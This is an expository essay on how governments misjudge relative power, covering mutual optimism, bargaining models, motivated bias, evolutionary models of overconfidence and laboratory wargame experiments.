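# Overconfidence and motivated misperception in judging relative power

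## What it means to misjudge relative power

Governments have to estimate their strength relative to their rivals when they decide whether to fight, how much to concede in a negotiation or what to spend on arms. The United States and China now make such estimates about artificial intelligence (AI). Political scientists and psychologists have studied errors in these estimates mostly through the history of wars, where mistakes do the most harm and where it eventually becomes clearer who was right.

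Much of this work starts from the puzzle that two governments can see much the same armies, economies and alliances and still reach incompatible conclusions about who would win a war. There is only one true probability that a given side would win, so at least one government must be wrong.

Scholars call it mutual optimism when two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent. In early 1904, Russia's and Japan's estimates added up to well over that. According to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Russian leaders thought their forces could almost certainly defeat Japan, so they refused serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked at once. The term "mutual optimism" is slightly misleading because neither side has to be cheerful, and Japan's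 leaders, who went on to win the war, were not.

### Power as a forecast

Relative power means what one state could achieve against another in a contest, not what it owns or spends. An analyst can start by counting tanks, or advanced AI models and the chips that run them, but then has to predict how well people will use the equipment, how the opponent will respond, how long each public will tolerate the losses, and who else will join in.

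These predictions can go wrong even when the count is right. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, notes that few people expected Germany's fast armoured offensive to defeat France in 1940, and that the British exaggerated how vulnerable the German economy was, partly because they thought it was already stretched to its limit. He adds that the combatants in both world wars paid too little attention to neutral states, although American entry did much to decide the first war, and Soviet and American involvement the second. A count of the original belligerents' forces would have omitted those states.

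Forecasts are also hard to assess. According to Jervis, only war can reveal the true military balance, and even war reveals it imperfectly. A general who gives his side nine chances in ten and loses may still have judged the odds correctly. The side that started the fighting lost in 30 to 35 percent of interstate wars after 1816, on a count that Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, takes from J. David Singer and Melvin Small. That figure may overstate how often states miscalculated, because Jervis argues that a state may rationally fight at poor odds if the gains from victory are large and defeat would be little worse than the concessions needed to keep the peace. He explains Japan's decision to go to war in 1904 partly in this way. The navy expected to lose half its ships, and the government thought its military position was deteriorating anyway.

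It helps to define a misperception as a judgement further from the truth than the available evidence warranted. Jervis uses the word more broadly, for inaccurate inferences and miscalculated consequences of any sort, but he is clear that judging a belief by its outcome often gives a different verdict from judging it by the reasoning behind it. His example is Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, who concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the status quo. Vansittart was right and military officials who disagreed were wrong, but Jervis doubts that Vansittart had better evidence or reasoned better than they did.

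Levy's own test mixes the two standards. As quoted in reading notes on his article by the blog Knowledge Should Be Free (2021), a wrong estimate of the military balance counts as a misperception if leaders ignored the uncertainties, if psychological, institutional or cultural factors distorted it, or if it was grossly wrong and luck had little to do with the result. The last condition seems too broad, because a government deceived by an enemy could be grossly wrong while reasoning well from what it knew.

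### Capabilities and intentions

Levy sorts misperceptions by whether a government misjudges capabilities or intentions, and whether they belong to an adversary or a third state. He leaves out a separate category for a state's own capabilities because military strength is relative, so a government that overrates its own army relative to an opponent's also underrates the opponent's.

Misjudging relative power mainly means misjudging capabilities, but it can also mean misjudging the intentions of third states. Whether an ally will fight depends on what it wants, and its decision can change the odds as much as another army would. Misjudging an adversary's intentions is a separate error, since a government can read the military balance correctly and still be badly wrong about what its rival wants or is resolved to do.

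The two kinds of error can also have opposite effects. RSIS (2023), the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, argues in an analysis of the war between Russia and Ukraine that states tend to exaggerate the threats around them and to be overconfident in their ability to deal with them. Threat inflation means rating a rival's capability or hostility higher than the evidence warrants, and the intelligence record contains many examples of it.

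### Three explanations of a wrong estimate

Fearon gives three reasons why two governments might hold conflicting estimates of the same war. Each can also explain why a single government's estimate is wrong.

The simplest explanation for misjudging relative power is missing information. A state knows things about its training, its war plans or its allies' promises that its rival does not. Another explanation is honest disagreement over ambiguous evidence. Everyone has the same facts, but those facts do not settle how a new weapon or doctrine will perform in battle, and competent analysts reach different conclusions. The remaining explanation is bias, a systematic slant in how someone handles evidence. Fearon's example is a leadership that comes to believe nationalist rhetoric about its soldiers' superior courage.

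Under Fearon's strict definition, a misjudgment of relative power is fully rational only if it results from missing information. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational agents with identical information should reach identical probabilities, which implies that analysts who share all the facts and still disagree are not fully rational. Fearon finds such disagreements entirely plausible and attributes them to people's unequal ability to handle a complex problem. It still seems worth distinguishing honest disagreement from bias, since an analyst can choose the wrong model of a future battle without favoring either side.

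Governments that lack information about each other's strength could in principle just share it, and both would gain from an agreed estimate that let them avoid a war. Fearon argues that each also wants a good deal, and so has reasons to exaggerate its strength or hide it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but a bluffing government would have said the same thing, and it had little effect. Three days before it was given, the German secretary of state had written that some "blustering" was certain to come from St Petersburg.

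Each explanation implies a different pattern of errors. If information was missing, people should revise their estimate once they have the facts, and outsiders who already had them should have done better. If the evidence was ambiguous, people with no stake in the answer should also disagree, some estimating too high and others too low. If the cause was bias, errors should lean one way across many judgements and persist after good information comes in.

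By these tests, Russia's mistake in 1904 looks in large part like missing information. Most European observers shared the Russian view, although their own countries were not fighting Japan. The major exception was the British, who had recently allied with Japan and knew more about its forces. However, a common European prejudice against an Asian army would have produced much the same pattern, so missing information is not the only possible explanation.

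The evidence from the First World War is more contested. American Heritage quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, who assert that almost every decision maker in 1914 predicted a fairly quick and easy victory, and that poor information cannot explain this. Jervis agrees that all the participants expected a short war but is less sure that they expected to win. The British foreign secretary and the German chancellor both made gloomy predictions, and one quantitative analysis of internal memoranda found pessimism, though its method has problems. As a counterexample to overconfidence, the American Heritage essay notes that British and French generals underrated their chances against Hitler between 1936 and 1939. Bias may well have affected judgments in 1914, but the record does not support the claim that nearly everyone was optimistic.

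### Motivated and unmotivated bias

A motivated bias is an error that serves a wish, fear or interest of the person or organisation judging. Jervis describes how one can arise before a war. Leaders who think that diplomacy is hopeless and that the military balance is moving against them face an intolerable choice, and they may exaggerate the chance of winning now to convince themselves that they have a way out. Their estimate of victory then becomes linked to the prospects for diplomacy, though the two should be independent.

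Organisations also have interests that can bias their judgement of power. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on misperception as a cause of war start from the hypothesis that large organisations want size, wealth and autonomy. If so, an air force seeking a bigger budget has reason to rate the enemy's bombers highly, but it also has reason to be optimistic about its own bombers when judging whether they can win a campaign it would like to lead. The direction of motivated bias therefore depends on what the person or organisation making the judgement stood to gain at the time.

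An unmotivated bias comes from ordinary mental shortcuts, such as expecting the next case to resemble the last one, and serves no wish or interest. In Tufts Now (2026), a scholar of international security argues that recent success made the United States overconfident in the war with Iran that year. The bias was unmotivated if officials simply expected earlier results to repeat against a different opponent, but partly motivated if success also made them want another war. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart. The habit of fitting new evidence to existing beliefs, which Jervis has described at length, can also be unmotivated.

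Psychologists call inflated beliefs about one's own qualities, control over events, and future "positive illusions". Applied to states, the idea suggests that leaders will overrate their own side more often than they underrate it. A commentary in War on the Rocks, which reviews military operations from the world wars to Afghanistan, calls overrating one's own capabilities the more consistent and costly error. That may be right, but a review of wars is weak evidence of how often each error occurs, because governments that underrate themselves may back down and stay at peace. Jervis warns that scholars study conflicts much more than peaceful relations.

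### Three kinds of overconfidence

The word overconfidence covers three separate errors. Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* after finding that researchers had often treated them as one.

Overestimation is believing that one's own performance or strength is greater than it is. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. Jervis lists a greatly exaggerated belief in strategic bombing among the errors that preceded the Second World War. An air force that planned its campaign on that belief overestimated what its bombers could do.

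Overplacement is ranking oneself too high compared with others. Russian leaders did this in 1904 when they ranked their army far above Japan's. Because power is relative, overplacement matters most directly for judging it. Psychologists had also studied this form of overconfidence the least. Moore and Healy found that roughly 5 percent of empirical studies of overconfidence examined it, compared with 64 percent for overestimation.

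Overprecision is being too sure that one's judgement is right, whichever side that judgement favours. When researchers ask people for ranges they are 90 percent sure contain the right answer, fewer than half of the ranges do. A military staff is overprecise if it gives a 90 percent chance that a campaign will last between six and ten weeks, but only half of its similar ranges prove right. A staff that is certain of defeat when the odds are even is also overprecise.

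Researchers detect overprecision by checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. Measuring calibration takes many judgements, for the reason Jervis gives about the forecast of nine chances in ten. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) is based on more than 60,000 assessments by nearly 2,000 national security officials.

Overestimation and overplacement can run in opposite directions. Moore and Healy explain this with a small model. Someone who has just taken a quiz has a rough impression of how she did and almost no information about anyone else. She estimates her own score by taking a weighted average of what she expected beforehand and what she now senses. Suppose she expected everyone to score 5 out of 10, but the quiz was unexpectedly hard and everyone scored 2. She might sensibly guess 3 for herself and 4 for the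 others, which overestimates her own score and also ranks her too low. On an easy quiz the pattern reverses, and people underestimate their scores while believing they beat everyone else.

This model follows from the ordinary rules of probability and involves no wishful thinking or faulty reasoning. So a pattern that looks like vanity can come from knowing less about others than about oneself. The model also complicates the idea that overconfidence explains war in general, since people facing a hard contest often become pessimistic about winning. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, participants gave themselves on average a 6 percent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. If states behave the same way, overplacement should be worst before wars that look easy.

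### When disagreement blocks a settlement

Fearon's bargaining model shows what a wrong estimate can do. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion, and fighting would cost each of them 10. The stronger side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning the whole prize. Fighting is then worth 80 minus 10, or 70, to that side, so it will accept any settlement that gives it at least that much.

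The weaker side puts the stronger side's chance of winning at 65 percent, leaving itself 35 percent. Fighting is worth 25 to it (35 minus 10), so it will give up as much as 75. The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to a contest, given what each believes. Here, those settlements give the stronger side between 70 and 75.

Now suppose the weaker side thinks the stronger side has a 55 percent chance of winning. It expects 45 minus 10, or 35, from fighting, so it will give up no more than 65. The stronger side still insists on 70, so no settlement is acceptable to both.

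The general rule follows in a few lines. Let V be the value of the prize, p the stronger side's estimate of its own chance, q the weaker side's estimate of that same chance, and c and d their respective costs. The stronger side accepts any share of at least pV − c. The weaker side gives up any share of at most qV + d. A settlement exists only if the first amount is no larger than the second, which means

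(p − q)V ≤ c + d.

The states can reach a settlement only if the gap between their two estimates, multiplied by the value of the prize, is no larger than the combined costs of the contest. With a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, they can disagree by up to 20 percentage points and still settle. At exactly 20, only one division of the prize is acceptable to both sides, and it leaves each indifferent between settling and fighting.

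| Stronger side's estimate of its chance | Weaker side's estimate of that chance | Least the stronger side accepts | Most the weaker side gives up | Settlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 70 | 75 | 70 to 75 |
| 80% | 55% | 70 | 65 | none |
| 80% | 80% | 70 | 90 | 70 to 90 |
| 55% | 55% | 45 | 65 | 45 to 65 |
| 90% | 65% | 80 | 75 | none |
| 90% | 90% | 80 | 100 | 80 to 100 |

Mutual optimism alone does not rule out a deal. In the table's top row, the sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 115 percent, but a settlement still exists because the costs of fighting outweigh the disagreement. When the stakes are higher, a smaller disagreement can prevent a deal. If the prize were worth 400 and the costs stayed the same, a disagreement of more than 5 points would do so. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when nations disagree about their relative strength.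 Levy similarly criticized this formula for leaving out how much the disputed interests were worth.

States can fail to reach a settlement even when one exists under the rule. Fearon shows that two governments may agree completely about the odds of winning and still fight, because one misjudges how much loss the other will accept or because neither can trust the other to keep its word later.

In this model, disagreement closes the bargaining range, while a shared error leaves it open. Suppose the stronger side's true chance of winning is 55 percent but both governments believe it is 80. They can avoid war by settling anywhere between 70 and 90, though the weaker side concedes more than it needed to, since accurate estimates would have put the range at 45 to 65. If the weaker side alone then discovers the truth, the range disappears, so better information on one side makes the dispute more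 dangerous.

A real advantage can have the same effect if the rival doesn't know about it. Suppose that, in the case where a settlement between 70 and 75 was possible, a secret breakthrough raises the stronger side's true chance of winning from 80 to 90 percent. It now wants at least 80, but the rival, unaware of the change, still offers no more than 75. If both sides had known of the improvement, they could have settled between 80 and 100. The advantage brings a better settlement only if the rival believes in it, and the rival can be hard to convince. Japan in 1904 had good private reasons to rate its army more highly than the Russians did, but, as Fearon observes, the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced how good its forces were.

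## Theories of why leaders misread evidence they have

Russian leaders in 1904 had little good evidence about Japan's army, but other governments have misread good evidence about a rival. Scholars have several explanations, which differ on whether the error serves leaders' wishes or interests and on whether it would lead them to overestimate or underestimate the rival.

### Fitting evidence to existing beliefs

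Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argues that decision-makers fit new information into their existing beliefs, an idea he developed at length in a 1976 book. A leader may, for example, believe that a rival is a backward country with a poor army. That belief affects which reports the leader notices. The leader also interprets ambiguous reports to fit the belief, then counts them as further support for it. The effect is stronger when the evidence is vaguer and when the leader was more confident to begin with.

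Jervis draws partly on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who briefly showed people playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People needed a longer look to identify the odd cards, and some at first mistook them for ordinary ones. Once they had recognised one odd card, they identified others much faster. They had no reason to prefer one colour over another, so this looks like an unmotivated bias.

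Keeping a belief despite contrary evidence can also be reasonable. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that what he took for a star had changed position, which a star should not do. He crossed out one observation and put a question mark beside the other, and so missed discovering Neptune. Jervis does not think he was foolish, since most odd readings are mistakes and a scientist who revised a well-supported theory after each one would get nowhere. Governments have an extra reason for caution because a rival may be trying to deceive them.

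Suppose an intelligence chief is 90 percent sure that a rival's army is weak, and she receives a report that would be twice as likely if the army were strong as if it were weak. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall only to about 82 percent, so she is right to still think the army is weak. After five such reports from independent sources, her confidence should be down to 22 percent. If she explains away each report as it arrives, she will still be 90 percent sure.

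Jervis expects contrary information to change a belief least when it arrives bit by bit, because each piece is small enough to dismiss or treat as an exception. The same information would be harder to ignore if it arrived all at once. He also thinks scholars and officials are more often too closed to new information than too open to it.

People also overlook that evidence for their own view may fit another view equally well. Before Germany invaded Norway in 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading toward the country. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and took their course as confirmation. At that stage the course was consistent with both a breakout and an invasion, so it should not have made either seem more likely than the other.

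Churchill and Vansittart turned out to be right about Nazi Germany, but Jervis points out that Churchill fitted each piece of ambiguous news into his existing beliefs just as Chamberlain did.

This theory predicts that leaders' errors will lean towards what they already believed, not necessarily towards their own side. A government that starts out in awe of a rival should go on overrating it. When power is shifting, estimates should lag behind the change, so governments should underrate rising rivals and overrate declining ones.

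In 1968 Jervis suspected that much apparent wishful thinking really came from expectations rather than hopes. American officials misjudged the political climate in Cuba in April 1961, when the United States backed an invasion by Cuban exiles. They may have believed what they hoped, but they also held a theory that Communist governments are unpopular, which would have misled them whatever they hoped. Jervis thought that when hopes and expectations conflict, people usually believe what they expect. The United States would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but it expected the opposite and read ambiguous signs as evidence for that.

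### Believing that a necessary policy will work

By the 1980s Jervis was giving wishes a larger role. In a 1988 article, he describes how commitment to a policy can distort a leader's estimates. The leader comes to see the policy as necessary, perhaps because giving it up would hurt him at home. If the policy also looks likely to fail, he must either abandon an important goal or risk a bloody war to reach it. He can avoid this painful choice by deciding that the policy will succeed because his threats are credible and his opponents will give way. To keep believing this, he may have to distort information about what they will do. Commitments often grow in small steps, so the government may never have made a disinterested assessment of how others would react.

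Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who wrote *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985) with Jervis, used motivated bias to explain why deterrence fails. Deterrence works when a challenger expects to lose more by acting than by leaving things as they are. Defenders usually try to strengthen it by adding forces or making the threat clearer. These steps may not help much against a leader who feels forced to act, because that pressure affects how he reads the threat.

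Jervis argues in *Deterrence and Perception* that defenders often assume a challenger is tempted by gains and has a wide range of choice, when it may expect grave losses if it does nothing. In the autumn of 1941, Japan expected its position to erode badly without a war. Many of its leaders also thought that the United States would fight only a limited war and then accept a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. That belief made war look like a way to avoid that decline, as the theory predicts.

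However, the case is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jervis doubts that Japan's leaders needed to expect victory before attacking. They saw giving up China as close to national death, which could have justified fighting at poor odds.

People also take risks to avoid losses that they would not take for gains. Most prefer a certain $10 to a 20 percent chance of $55. But when the choice is between a certain loss of $10 and a 20 percent chance of losing $55, most take the gamble, although it costs them $11 on average. A leader facing a certain loss might likewise accept bad odds while judging them correctly. A decision to fight is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence unless there is a record of what the leader thought the odds were.

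Jervis had earlier suggested spotting such distortions by looking for beliefs that support the same conclusion but are not logically connected. Whether a defeat would be disastrous has little to do with whether victory is possible. Yet most Americans who thought it important to win in Vietnam also thought the United States could win, and most who thought defeat would do little harm thought the country could not.

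Finnish opinion divided similarly in late 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded a military base in Finland. Finns who thought a concession would have grave consequences also believed the Soviets would drop the demand if Finland stood firm. Those who thought a concession would do little harm believed the Soviets would fight. Jervis thinks the second group was probably right on both points. A convenient set of beliefs is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that any of the beliefs is false.

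Motivated bias should make leaders optimistic before an attack they feel forced to make. A government that wants to avoid a confrontation may instead exaggerate its rival's strength.

### Estimates that suit an organisation

In the 1930s the British feared that Germany would destroy London from the air at the start of a war. Jervis reports that they overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25. They extrapolated their estimate from a few raids on London in the First World War, and nobody produced a competing study, although much of British policy depended on the answer. They also misunderstood the German air force. Germany had built it mainly to support ground troops, and it had no plans or aircraft for a strategic bombing campaign.

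Memories of the earlier raids explain part of this error, but Jervis thinks that motives mattered more. The Royal Air Force produced much of the intelligence, and its existence as a separate service depended on the belief that bombing could decide a war. If it had recognised that German aircraft were mainly meant to support the army, people might have asked whether British aircraft should do the same.

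Politicians on both sides of the debate over Germany also found the estimate useful. Those who favoured appeasement took it as evidence that war would be terribly destructive and that Britain should spend on aircraft instead of a large army that might tie it to France. Their opponents could use it to argue that Germany was aggressive and that Britain needed more aircraft. Because so many people benefited from the error, few had a reason to check the estimate.

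This account explains the direction of the error well, but it may be too easy to construct. Jervis finds a motive for everyone who accepted the high estimate, including people who disagreed about nearly everything else. A critic could reply that people who all believe the same thing probably share the same poor information. The lack of checking supports Jervis, however, because people who were innocently mistaken about something so important should have tried harder to get it right.

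An organisation can have a stake in an estimate even if it has no weapons of its own. Allen Dulles, a former head of the CIA, claimed that his agency could largely avoid bending facts because it did not make policy and was not attached to any particular military hardware. Jervis replied that the CIA had developed a view of the Cold War in which espionage and subversion mattered a great deal. The agency would lose its special place in government if officials decided that these activities no longer mattered so much.

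A slanted estimate could also come from professional experience. Jervis cites an experiment in which DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave executives from different departments the same information about a hypothetical company and asked what would be best for the company as a whole. Their answers strongly reflected their departments. They may have been defending their budgets, but a sales manager who has spent years on sales problems will probably notice sales problems first. Evidence that an organisation favours a certain estimate does not show whether the cause is self-interest or experience.

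Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), treats false optimism about the outcome as a cause of war in its own right. Organisations that want a campaign approved can create that optimism. Dan Altman (2015), in *The Strategist's Curse*, explains how a government could become too optimistic even if none of its planners favoured any plan. Leaders usually compare several plans and choose the one that looks best. Every estimate contains some error, and a plan is more likely to look best if the error is in its favour. Leaders therefore tend to choose a plan whose prospects the planners overrated.

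Suppose a staff considers three plans, each with a true 50 percent chance of success, and its estimate for each plan is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The estimates are correct on average. But seven times in eight, at least one plan will be estimated at 60 percent, so the estimate for the best-looking plan averages 57.5 percent. The two plans the staff rejects look worse than they are, with estimates averaging about 46 percent. With ten plans, the estimate for the best-looking one averages almost exactly 60 percent.

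A careful leader could correct for this by lowering the estimated chances of the chosen plan, much as an experienced bidder at an auction bids less than her own estimate because the highest bidder has probably overvalued the prize. Leaders are therefore subject to the curse only if they overlook how they selected the plan, but they need not want a war or think highly of themselves. The same problem arises when a government goes to war only if its prospects look good enough, because the wars it starts will include a disproportionate number in which it overrated its chances.

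### Positive illusions

Of these theories, Johnson's in *Overconfidence and War* most directly predicts overconfidence about one's own side. He argues that states are no more rational than the people in them and suffer from the same positive illusions. These illusions could lead a leader to overrate his soldiers, assume that the campaign will follow his plan, or give too little weight to bad luck. If leaders on both sides do this, the result is mutual optimism.

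*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman 2011) cites psychological research in which people overrate themselves but judge third parties without bias. If overconfidence explains leaders' errors, neutral observers should therefore estimate a war's outcome better than either participant, at least when everyone has the same information. Belief persistence gives no reason to expect this, because neutrals can hold outdated beliefs too.

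Moore and Healy found that people are often pessimistic about hard contests. This poses a problem for the theory, because leaders facing a war that looks difficult might be pessimistic too.

A leader's illusions affect policy only if they survive the government's decision-making process. Open debate can check them, because political opponents have a reason to look for weaknesses in a war plan. A regime that punishes people for bringing bad news can amplify them. But debate may not help if the participants share the same illusion about their country, and Johnson and colleagues think such biases may, if anything, be worse in groups and states than in individuals. Johnson has looked for these effects in wargames and in crises that did and did not lead to war.

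### Models in which overconfidence pays

If overconfidence leads to harmful mistakes, it is puzzling that it is so common, because people should learn to avoid it or evolution should have removed it. Johnson and Fowler's *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009) presents a mathematical model in which overconfidence spreads because it benefits those who have it.

In the model, two individuals each decide whether to claim a single prize worth r. If only one does, that individual takes the prize without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the stronger one takes the prize. If neither does, both get nothing.

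Each individual claims the prize if it thinks it is stronger than its rival. In the simplest version of the model, it overestimates or underestimates its rival's strength by a fixed amount, with equal probability. An overconfident individual also overestimates its own strength, an underconfident one underestimates it, and an unbiased one judges it correctly. Strategies that earn more become more common, because those who use them have more offspring or because others copy them.

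What happens next depends on how much the prize is worth compared with the cost of fighting.

| Prize divided by cost of fighting | Stable populations in the simplest version |
|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | Everyone is overconfident |
| Between 1/3 and 1.5 | A mix of overconfident and underconfident individuals, or everyone unbiased if perception errors are small enough |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone is underconfident, or, with moderate uncertainty, a mix of very underconfident and unbiased individuals |

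The figure of 1.5 comes from a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Suppose the prize is worth 30, a fight costs each side 10, and everyone overrates their own strength by the size of the perception error, which is the level of bias that the model favours. Someone slightly less confident than the rest will make fewer claims. Some of the claims she gives up are against rivals who are barely weaker than she is. She would have won these, and because such rivals also claim half the time, each is worth 30 minus half of 10, or 25. The other claims she gives up are against much stronger rivals who always claim, so each would have cost her 10. If perception errors are small, the two situations arise about equally often, and she gives up 25 for every 10 she saves. Caution is a losing strategy as long as

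r − c/2 > c, or r > 1.5c.

An overconfident individual can also win a prize when a stronger rival mistakenly stands aside. With the same numbers, a weaker claimant gains 30 if the rival stands aside and loses 10 otherwise, so claiming brings a gain on average if the rival stands aside more than a quarter of the time.

Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which perception errors vary in size, as they probably do in reality. Overconfidence then prevails when the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost of fighting, and underconfidence prevails below that. An unbiased population is stable only exactly at the threshold. If winning a fight costs only a fifth as much as losing one, the threshold falls to 0.45.

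The favoured bias also grows with uncertainty about rivals. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect overconfidence to be especially strong in international relations, with new technologies and against untested enemies, provided the prize is large enough relative to the losses from fighting. When the prize is too small, the same uncertainty favours excessive caution. The model does not predict overconfidence about a war that would ruin both sides. Johnson and Fowler suggest that people may have inherited the bias from a time when fighting did less damage relative to what the winner could gain.

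Johnson and colleagues tested a similar idea in an agent-based model, a simulation in which each competing state follows its own rules. The simulation usually starts with 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state judges its own strength by multiplying its true resources by a confidence factor, so a state with a factor of 2 overestimates its resources by double. The median factor at the start is 1, so the typical state is unbiased. All states see their rivals' true resources.

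In each round, states collect resources from their provinces and estimate their chance of defeating each neighbour. A state attacks the neighbour it thinks it is most likely to beat, if it puts that chance above 50 percent. It divides its resources among all the wars it is fighting, and true resources then determine each side's actual chance of winning. The winner takes a province. If a state loses its capital, its remaining provinces become independent and inherit its confidence factor.

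Across 200 simulation runs, overconfident states came to dominate, though extremely overconfident ones did badly. Most runs ended with a single state controlling the map. In one typical run, the surviving strategy overrated its own resources about fourfold.

Johnson and colleagues attribute this success partly to overconfident states fighting more wars, which they compare to buying more lottery tickets. Many of these states overreach and perish, but a few win repeatedly and grow so large that later wars become easier. Overconfident states also more often join an attack on a neighbour that others are already attacking, which forces the victim to divide its defences. The model allows no defensive alliances, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge could protect weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfidence.

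Overconfidence helps even more if states refuse to attack without a large advantage. If every state requires a 70 percent chance of victory before it attacks, an unbiased state with a true chance of 60 percent does not attack, while an overconfident state with the same true chance thinks its chance is 75 percent, attacks, and wins six times in ten. If states are willing to attack at less than even odds, underconfidence does better, because it keeps them out of wars they would probably lose.

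Overconfident states do well in these models even though true strength decides every fight and the models assume that these states misjudge their own. They succeed because they act more often when acting is to their advantage. In the example with the 70 percent rule, an unbiased state could get the same result by lowering its requirement to 55 percent. Johnson and colleagues recognise that aggression or a taste for risk might also lead to more attacks, but they argue that overconfidence works better because an overconfident state still considers the odds and needs only a simple rule.

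The models also measure how well a strategy does, and a successful strategy can be bad for the individuals who meet. In the simplest version of Johnson and Fowler's model, closely matched individuals fight a quarter of the time if both are unbiased and half the time if both have the favoured level of overconfidence. Pairs with that level of overconfidence also fight half the time when they are too unequal for unbiased individuals ever to fight. With a prize of 30 and a cost of 10 for each individual who fights, such an unequal pair would receive 30 between them if unbiased, but an average of 20 if overconfident, because half of their meetings would end in a fight.

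As in the lottery comparison, the last state on the map is usually overconfident, but any given overconfident state may still be unlikely to be the last. The competitors in both models also cannot negotiate. Real governments can often get much of what they would win in a war by bargaining instead, and they do so more easily when their estimates are accurate.

### Whether rational governments could make the same mistakes

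All these theories add psychological explanations to Fearon's account, in which rational governments reach conflicting estimates because each has private information and reasons to bluff. If private information can explain the conflicting estimates on its own, the psychological explanations may be largely unnecessary.

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue that under certain conditions, optimism on both sides cannot cause war. A government that sees its rival choose war should consider what the rival must know, and become less optimistic as a result.

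Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 5. Each state's army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each state knows only its own army's strength. Evenly matched armies each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a strong army beats a weak one 80 percent of the time. A state with a strong army therefore estimates its chance of winning at 65 percent, the average of 50 and 80. If both armies are strong, the two states' estimates add up to 130 percent.

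Suppose also that either state can insist on an equal split, so that war happens only if both prefer it. War seems to be worth 60 (65 minus 5) to a strong state, which is better than the 50 it would get from the split. But a weak state would put its own chance of winning at 35 percent and take the split. A rival that wants to fight must therefore be strong, so the true chance of winning is 50 percent and war is worth only 45. A rational state that works this out loses its optimism and takes the split, so mutual optimism does not cause a war.

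Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar (2011) reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that the result depends on assuming either side can secure peace on its own. In standard models of crisis bargaining, one state makes a demand without knowing how strong the other is, and a refusal can lead to war.

In the same example, suppose everyone knows that the first state is strong, but only the second knows the strength of its own army. A strong rival would concede up to 55 to avoid war, and a weak one up to 85. If the first state demands 55, it gets 55. If it demands 85, it has an even chance of getting 85 or fighting a strong rival, a war worth 45 to it, so it gets 65 on average. It is therefore rational to demand 85 and accept the risk of war. If war follows, the first state has put its chance of winning at 65 percent and the rival has put its own at 50, so their estimates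 add up to 115 percent even though both reasoned soundly.

After the refusal, the first state knows that its rival is strong, and both would now do better to settle near 50. But the first state cannot simply offer that. If refusing the first demand reliably brought a better offer, weak rivals would refuse too, and the first state could no longer tell from a refusal that its rival was strong. Fearon described this incentive to bluff.

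Fey and Ramsay assume that war requires both sides to prefer it to a settlement that either side can secure. Slantchev and Tarar assume that a state may have to gamble on what its rival will accept. The second assumption seems closer to most crises, where a government can avoid war only by accepting terms the other side chooses. All four authors assume that the two governments would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information, and that each reasons correctly about the other.

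Bias can enter where these shared assumptions fail. A leader with inflated beliefs about his own army need not lower his estimate when the rival stands firm, because he can conclude that the rival is bluffing or mistaken. A leader who needs his policy to succeed has a motive to reach the same conclusion. Leaders without either bias could also keep their estimates if the two governments started with different views about how a new weapon would perform.

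The rationalist models also show why diagnosing bias from a list of wars is risky. In the second example, the first state's estimate of 65 percent is correct because it would win 65 percent of the time if it fought every rival it met. But it fights only the strong ones, and wins half of those wars. A historian who studied only the wars would find that the state regularly put its chance of winning at 65 percent but won 50 percent of the time, and might call it overconfident.

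Better evidence would include governments' estimates from disputes they settled peacefully, but without a war it is hard to know whether those estimates were right. In a laboratory, researchers can give people the same information, calculate their true chances of winning, and observe the contests they decline as well as the ones they enter.

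## Experiments on confidence, power and aggression

In 2006 Johnson, the political scientist Rose McDermott and several colleagues used a laboratory wargame to test the link between overconfidence and war. About 200 volunteers each led a fictitious country in a dispute over diamonds. Before playing, they predicted their rank among all the players. During the game they could negotiate with their opponent or attack.

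The ranks of 200 players always average 100.5, so an unbiased group's predictions should average about the same. Players who launched unprovoked attacks expected to rank about 60th on average, and players who avoided war expected to rank about 75th. The latter also overplaced themselves, though less than the attackers, so overplacement did not always lead to an attack.

Participants who expected to do best tended to do worst. This is compatible with the simulation by Johnson and colleagues, in which a few overconfident states dominated the map but many others were eliminated.

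Men ranked themselves higher than women did and attacked more often. *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) summarises the earlier result as overconfidence among men but not among women. Some other difference between the sexes could therefore explain part of the link between self-ranking and attack. The players ranked themselves before playing, so they were not justifying an attack they had already made. But the experimenters did not assign confidence at random, and competitive people may both rank themselves highly and like to attack.

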